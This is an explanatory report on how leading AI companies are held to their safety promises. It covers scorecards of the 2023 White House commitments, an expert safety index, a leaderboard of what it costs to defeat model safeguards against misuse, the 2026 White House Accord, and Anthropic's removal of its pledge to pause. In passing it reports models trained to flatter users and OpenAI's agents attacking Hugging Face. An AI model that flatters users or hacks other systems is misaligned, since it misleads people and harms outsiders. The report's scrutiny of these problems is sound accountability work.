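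Counts also give every paper the same weight, regardless of its commercial value or quality. A company that cared only about sales would have written some of the 31 papers on human feedback. Others in that group study methods that are years from use, such as having two models argue in front of a human judge, and don't benefit customers yet. Delaney and colleagues warn that a company may design safety tests that look rigorous but that its own models can easily pass. A paper on such a test counts as much as one on a demanding test.

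Some papers are partly advertising. Ahmed and colleagues note that companies may publish on responsible AI to please regulators or improve their reputation, and Strauss and colleagues say alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products well known. A paper published to attract attention can still be useful. The motive matters more when considering what a company hasn't published, because it has an incentive to publish its successes first.

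Unflattering results are better evidence of a company's sincerity than a long list of papers. Anthropic has published several such results on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. In one paper, researchers found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so training on human feedback can teach a model to flatter. Anthropic and its competitors all depend on that kind of training, and Anthropic could have kept the finding to itself.

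## Scorecards of company promises and practices

The leading companies have made promises about safety and ethics that outsiders can check, although a company that publishes little safety research has usually not broken one. Academic researchers have scored companies on the promises they made to the White House in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute regularly grades companies on their practices.

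### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI was not among the 16. The commitments carried no penalties, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues.

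*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the White House text.

| Commitment | What it involves | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model before release, with outside help, to find dangerous abilities | 3 |
| Information sharing | Telling governments and other companies about risks | 4 |
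| Model weight security | Protecting unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
| Watermarking and provenance | Helping people recognise images and sound made by AI | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publishing a model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and test results | 7 |
| Research on societal risks | Empowering safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children | 4 |
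| Society's greatest challenges | Using AI against problems such as cancer, and educating workers and the public | 3 |

The White House described some commitments in more detail than others, which affects how much each one counts toward a company's score. Public reporting accounts for 7 of the 30 indicators, or 23% of the score. Protecting a model from theft accounts for only 3, or 10%, although a theft could do far more damage than a missing report.

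A company gets one point for an indicator if its own public documents show that it did what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. Two of the four researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. They disagreed on the rest partly because the promises are so vague, and all four researchers then discussed those decisions.

One indicator comes from a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, but the White House text does not define the word. Wang and colleagues decided that, to pass, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Of the 16 companies, only Google and Inflection passed, because their teams assess products before launch and can use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

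OpenAI was one of them. It scored zero because its documents did not show that its safety teams had any power, though the teams may have had some. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so the score did not reflect Jan Leike's complaint that his team had struggled to get compute.

### OpenAI first, Apple last

OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic followed with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%, while Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%. IBM's 53.3% was the highest score among the rest, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 53.3% in the results section of their published conference paper, 54% in its abstract and 52% in the version of the abstract on the conference website.

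The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier ModelForum, an industry association for AI safety. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the promises suited the first group's businesses better. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard them means little.

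Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from its own staff. (The body of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, which cannot be right. Five companies with at most two points each could earn only 10 of the 48 points available, or 20.8%.)

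All 16 companies reported what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and such a report also serves as an advertisement. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government access to their models for risk assessments. They were also the only two to show that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. These results fit the prediction that companies will do the safety work that helps them sell their products.

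Watermarking had the highest average score, 92.2%, but many companies passed only because they make no images or sound. Each of these companies automatically gets four points. One with 11 of 30 points overall scores 36.7%, but without the watermarking points it would have 7 of 26, or 26.9%. The eight companies that do make images or sound averaged 83.9% on watermarking, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

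### When a company says nothing

Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have kept the other seven promises without publishing evidence and scored zero on them. It may have had a good reason not to publish, since details of its security could help a thief. If half of the missing points reflect silence rather than inaction, the companies kept about 77% of their promises instead of 53%.

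Wang and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that companies made these promises in public, say they support transparency and control what they publish. Any company that thinks its score is too low can raise it by releasing more evidence. At least one company earned each of the points for weight security, so it must be possible to disclose something without inviting theft. This is a good argument for measuring accountability this way, but a zero still doesn't show that a company did nothing.

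A point can be misleading too, because the researchers gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company was also doing the opposite. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues write that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the promises, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A yes-or-no indicator gives a company the same score whether it tested for one week or six months.

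Whether a bug bounty programme fulfils a company's promise can depend on how the assessor interprets that promise. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, although the commitments covered them. Wang and colleagues, however, gave OpenAI full marks for third-party reporting. OpenAI may have changed the programme by the end of 2024, or the two assessments may have applied different standards. Stein-Perlman also thought the promise was so vague that a bounty excluding many model problems arguably kept it.

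The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models in 2022 got the same point as one that started testing because of its commitment to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether anything changed.

The scores use evidence only up to 31 December 2024, when the companies were selling much weaker models. Since then, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta's bug bounties now cover some catastrophic risks. But the institute also reports that four of these companies weakened their pause pledges, and OpenAI has closed another of its safety-related teams. The security of model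 weights is as hard to judge as before. The institute left spending on it out of its index because companies so rarely disclose that spending.

### What the experts' grades measure

The institute's summer 2026 index compares nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, which the institute's staff collected from company documents, news reports, outside tests and the survey of companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, then graded the companies.

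The indicators fall into six domains, and the experts graded only the domains they knew well. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. "Current harms" includes safety tests, privacy and serious incidents, while "existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
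|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. OpenAI fell from C+ to C since the previous edition, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. A small change in grade between editions may therefore have little to do with the company.

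Existential safety is the weakest domain across the industry. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, got a C− for current harms but an F for existential safety. That fits the prediction that companies underinvest in preparing for future dangers. However, the experts graded against an absolute standard, and nobody yet knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people, so the low grades may partly reflect the difficulty of the problem.

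The institute's comments on who can stop a release are more useful than its grades because they describe arrangements that a company could change. OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that oversees the company's preparedness work. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no procedure linking worrying test results to release decisions. Where executives have the final say, they can choose how far to follow their company's safety framework.

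A written policy can also make a company look better than it is. The institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonably good, but criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. The reviewers could count this against Meta because they could use news reports. Under Wang and colleagues' method, it would have counted only if Meta had disclosed it.

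### How much the grades depend on the graders

The four companies that did not answer the survey took the last four places. Careless companies may also be more likely to ignore surveys, or the reviewers may have given lower grades because there was less evidence to judge. Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, and this suggests that answering does not help much by itself.

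Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would add 0.4 to a company's domain score and about 0.07 to its overall score. xAI was 0.05 short of a D−, so on these assumptions it would have passed if it had answered the survey. It had answered the previous one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

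Reviewers were free to weight the indicators differently, though. Suppose a company deserves an A (4.0) for its own tests and a D (1.0) for letting outsiders test its models. A reviewer who weights both equally would give it 2.5, a C+, while one who puts 80% of the weight on outside tests would give it 1.6, a D+. The institute defends this freedom as a way to use the experts' judgement, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the reviewers agreed on a C or split between a B and a D.

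The institute is an advocate as well as an assessor. Another of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Someone who opposes the ban would probably not count an endorsement as good safety practice. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but people who work in this field usually have opinions about it. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

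This matters most for Mistral, the French company in last place, whose leaders play down or dismiss the risks from the most advanced AI, according to the institute. A company that thinks the danger is remote will see no need to plan for it, and the index marks it down for having no plan. But this disagreement explains only part of Mistral's result, because its average without the existential safety domain would be at most 0.40 (0.33 × 6 ÷ 5), which is still an F.

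Both scorecards rely on what companies write about themselves. The institute admits it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Testing the products directly avoids this problem.

### Testing the safeguards themselves

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published such a test in July 2026. It compared how well the safeguards on four companies' models withstood attempts to get help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a reliable way past each model's safeguards, so a higher figure means a safer model.

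The cost of defeating a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that defeating either would cost more than $14,000. The safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to defeat, with Grok's the weakest at $58.

xAI's result matches its F in the index, but Google's does not match its C. The reviewers gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI identical grades for risk assessment and for current harms, yet the safeguards on OpenAI's model were at least 46 times as expensive to defeat. Part of the explanation may be timing, because the index's evidence closed in early June, before Fable 5 reached the public. The index also rewards a company for running tests, employing outside testers and publishing the results. A company can do all that and still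 release a model with weak safeguards.

FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found has a known defence that other companies already use in their products. Google can afford these defences, so its poor result is more likely to reflect its priorities than a lack of money or knowledge. Google may also have judged that stricter safeguards would block too many harmless requests.

Theory gives little reason to expect strong defences, because few customers would notice the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless built much stronger defences than two of their rivals, which is some evidence of conviction. But they also had a commercial reason, since a company that expects the government to block an unsafe model will pay for safeguards whatever its values. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national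 security, and that similar restrictions later applied to Sol.

The figures cover only deliberate misuse of one model from each company, not bias, privacy, or whether a model might cause harm on its own. FAR.AI also warns that the two strongest models resisted only the attacks it tried and that a skilled attacker could do better. The size of the gap between models is more reliable than any single price because all four models faced the same attacks.

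### The White House Accord of 2026

The Trump administration obtained its own set of promises on 29 September 2026. The president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). xAI, which had not joined in 2023, signed this time, but Amazon and Microsoft did not.

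The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of the four promises. Each company will:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and to see that problems are fixed;
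- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will also assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The last two promises go furthest beyond those of 2023. Companies agreed then to let outsiders attack their models, but they did not agree to have an outsider check their whole system of controls or to make a board committee responsible for repairs. The promise about hacking is also new, and it came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

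The Accord does not mention bias, privacy, children or watermarks, so it omits most of the ethics work in the 2023 commitments. None of its four promises requires a company to publish anything. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific, suit the companies that make them and allow the public to check the results. The Accord suits its signatories somewhat better than the 2023 commitments did, since most of the signatories build frontier models. But if the auditors report only to the board, a researcher using the 2025 scoring method might have to give companies zeros for promises they had kept.

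The Accord does not set up a common government auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so much will depend on the auditors. A company could choose a lenient one or restrict what a strict one may see. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report and OpenAI's dispute with three dismissed researchers over contact with outside organisations suggest that access will be contentious, even at companies that invite evaluators in.

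The companies have since agreed to some dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December 2026, says they will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance. Outsiders should find it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but harder to tell whether its minimum standards are demanding.

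### What could enforce the Accord

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Zachary Basu of Axios sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. Until Congress does so, a company that finds a promise too expensive can drop it without a fine.

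Existing law may still give the promises some force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. People harmed by a model could sue and argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor, since six leading companies had promised to. If a court agreed, the company would have to pay for more of the harm, but nobody knows whether courts will accept the argument.

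The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, could act sooner. It is investigating several leading AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. A company might face such a charge if it announced controls to reassure its customers but never introduced them, although Baker Botts does not connect the investigation with the Accord. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the government's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how to apply existing liability laws to AI companies. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

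Baker Botts expects the FTC to demand documents and testimony from executives. If those documents included the auditors' reports, the FTC could see whether a company had kept its promises, even though the Accord does not require the company to tell the public.

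## The pledge to pause, and how companies weakened it

In their 2023 promises to the White House, companies committed to testing their models but not to stopping if a test went badly. Companies address this in safety frameworks, where they say in advance what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023, and its later revisions show how much a company can change such a promise without renaming the document.

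### How a safety framework works

Anthropic (2023) called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, "scaling" being its word for making models more capable. The policy covers only catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it leaves out most ethics work. It works in five steps:

1. Anthropic names a dangerous ability. One was helping people cause a catastrophe far more effectively than search engines and textbooks do. Another was an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help.
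2. It designs tests for that ability, such as a set of tasks a model would need to master before it could survive on its own.
3. It sets a threshold. For self-copying, this was success on half of the tasks.
4. It decides which safeguards a model above the threshold needs. Criminals and terrorists must be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model, and experts who try to get catastrophic help from it must fail.
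5. It stops if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its models at the time at level 2, described level 3 in detail, and left level 4 to be defined later.

In what became its pause pledge, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government.

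The tests had to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic therefore planned to repeat them after every fourfold increase in a model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more chips. It aimed for tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If a test triggers at 100 units and the danger begins at 600, a model that shows no warning signs at 99 units has its next test at 396, well short of the danger. If Anthropic tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would come at 792, which is too late.

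If a test triggered and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. It could continue if the test proved too cautious, but only after writing a better one. If the model had already passed the next level, executives would have to consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe. A footnote said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in Anthropic's.

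But Anthropic chose the thresholds and ran the tests, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in February 2025. The 16 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and four more joined later. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

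By the end of 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. Mistral was not on the list. The Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could keep the promise by setting them very high.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic loosened parts of its policy well before 2026. After the first year, it reviewed its own compliance and found small lapses, which it judged to pose minimal risk. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The October 2024 version extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold gap, which Anthropic said nobody could yet measure with confidence. It added a threshold for models that speed up AI research,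 but also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before building models that needed the one below. In May it stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users. That may be right, but the change still made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put the level 3 safeguards into use.

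These changes left the central pledge in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still presented as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains that commitment. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide steps unilaterally.

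The table compares the two policies for a model whose safeguards are not ready. The right-hand column applies only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to bring about in one year the AI progress that would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

| Situation | Policy of 2023 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay, for as long as it has a significant lead |
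| Rivals are close, and all have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless | Pause | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing | Pause | No clear duty; Anthropic uses its judgement |

The lead also limits how long a delay must last. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed a year to finish its safeguards, the promise would delay it by at most four months. "Significant" is undefined, so Anthropic decides when the lead has gone. The third row shows the most important change, because models of competition predict the strongest pressure to cut corners in a close race with a careless rival.

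Anthropic has since softened the wording without restoring the promise. By July 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Under this wording, Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its commitment.

### What Anthropic added

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it publicly grades itself. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but says they are not hard commitments. It met one goal, to launch new security research projects by early April 2026, and then replaced it with more detailed goals. A harder goal was to find more ways past its chemical and biological filters than all its bug bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early,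 using an automated system that it compared with bounties on its biological filters.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, splits its case on misbehaving models into claims that readers can dispute one by one, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If Anthropic wants to proceed partly because rivals' models pose similar dangers, a Risk Report must compare the company's safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

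An outside expert must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost complete copy, and publishes an opinion. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand a review and has had to approve the reviewer.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the roadmap and the reports as gains in transparency in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They replaced a clause that required Anthropic to act when its safeguards fell short, whereas most of the new duties require it to explain itself.

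### A threshold reached in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a document for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. The policy allows this because a doubling in the pace of progress meets the threshold whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

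The case was already close in August, when Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Under the 2023 approach, Anthropic had to pause when a threshold was crossed unless the matching safeguards were ready. Now it responds with plans for more ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and outside review, none of which requires it to stop. The promise to delay could still apply if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for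 its safety. Clear evidence that competitors are behind will be hard to find in a close race, and evidence about their safety depends largely on what they disclose.

Anthropic said it was still working out what the threshold implied. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic's founders told investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI's abilities. Outsiders cannot assess the decision properly because forecasts for future models were redacted from METR's assessment.

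### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

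Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but such uncertain evidence did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Anthropic also cited a turn in American politics towards competitiveness and growth.

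Anthropic also feared that no company could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to admit the problem before reaching those levels.

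Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode sees the new version as one of the signs that Anthropic no longer lives up to its image. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his charge that the new version abandons the company's promises to slow or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied at length, and Zvi summarises his defence of the policy changes as a need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. This strategy is coherent, but it makes nearly any pause look like a mistake, because a pause puts Anthropic's place at the frontier at risk.

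GovAI leaves open whether the update will do more good than harm. It thinks the outcome depends on how Anthropic carries out the update and how other companies react. It considers honesty about constraints better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Two of Anthropic's rivals had already allowed themselves such an excuse. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical risk. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it rated high or lower. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger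 had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than that developer.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, the company could pause development or release if a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, but it could also respond with further measures such as more precise tests. In February 2025 the company recast its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

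In its framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. But a risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model, or one that anyone could download, already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own did not meet the definition.

By April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, all four companies had therefore made some allowance for what others do, counting Anthropic's exception of October 2024. The Future of Life Institute's finding that four companies weakened their pause pledges fits this history. The allowances vary in how generous they are. OpenAI attached public conditions to its exception, while Google DeepMind made its whole set of safeguards depend on what the rest of the industry does.

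### Competition or candour

Hermle's argument that voluntary policies last only until they become expensive fits the timing well. Anthropic kept its pledge while the safeguards were affordable, and said that level 3 came at a reasonable cost. It withdrew the pledge when it expected the next levels to cost far more. It gave competition as its main reason, although in 2023 it had refused to treat other companies' risks as an excuse.

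The case for the kinder reading is that the pledge had become misleading, because employees, customers and governments might have relied on a pause that Anthropic would not have carried out. A company that wanted only to escape its obligations could have kept the pledge and quietly chosen weak definitions for level 4. Anthropic instead announced the change and accepted outside reviews that can embarrass it, as METR's calculation of 1.97 did. It has also shown that it will sometimes stop when no rule requires it to. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

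But most of Anthropic's reasons do not show that the old promise was unworkable. A company that has promised to wait for adequate safeguards has to wait if nobody can build them, and the 2023 clause covered exactly that case. Inconclusive tests are a reason for caution, and Anthropic treated them that way in practice. Only the argument about rivals supports removing the duty to pause, so the two readings largely describe the same event. Anthropic's new promise is more truthful, and it shows that the company will not bind itself to stop while careless rivals continue.

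Whether weakening the pledge made the world less safe depends on how rivals would have reacted to a pause. Anthropic assumes they would have kept going. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible promise to go slowly can make rivals more careful, but Anthropic's promise was less credible because its own board could rewrite it.

### What the law requires

A law could make a pledge to pause harder for a company to rewrite. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, and the European Union's AI Act has similar provisions. Anthropic regards the spread of these requirements as one of its policy's successes.

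California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to explain any material change within 30 days. The law does not specify which commitments the framework must include, and it does not require a pause. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on computing, or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

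The duty to follow a published framework also gives companies a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. If he is right, the law holds Anthropic to the less demanding document.

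New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The European rules come nearest to a duty to pause. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and most leading companies have signed a code of practice that offers one way to comply. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing these risks and agree to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, which can mean withholding or withdrawing a model. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or recall a model. Meta refused to sign the code, though the EU's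 AI Act still applies to it.

Amodei now wants American regulators to be able to block companies from releasing a model, and from training it or using it internally. This would remove Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning its pledge, at least among American companies, because a careless rival would have to stop too.

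## OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

Anthropic could withdraw its pause pledge because its board has the final say on its safety policy, so it matters a great deal who chooses the directors. At most companies the shareholders do, and they usually want a return on their money. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given much of the power to choose directors to a body with a public mission, a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

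Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) contrasts this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner.

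The law allows such directors to give up profit but does little to force them to. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, so someone harmed by an AI model cannot bring such a suit. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

### OpenAI's capped profits

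OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $130 million in donations, far too little to train the largest models. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. The company limited what investors could earn, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in.

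The limit on investors' returns was so high that it would matter only after enormous success, so it hardly weakened the incentive to make money. The nonprofit's control of the company was a more serious safeguard. Most of the nonprofit's directors were required to have no financial stake in the company, and only those directors could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which had promised about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board.

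### Five days in November 2023

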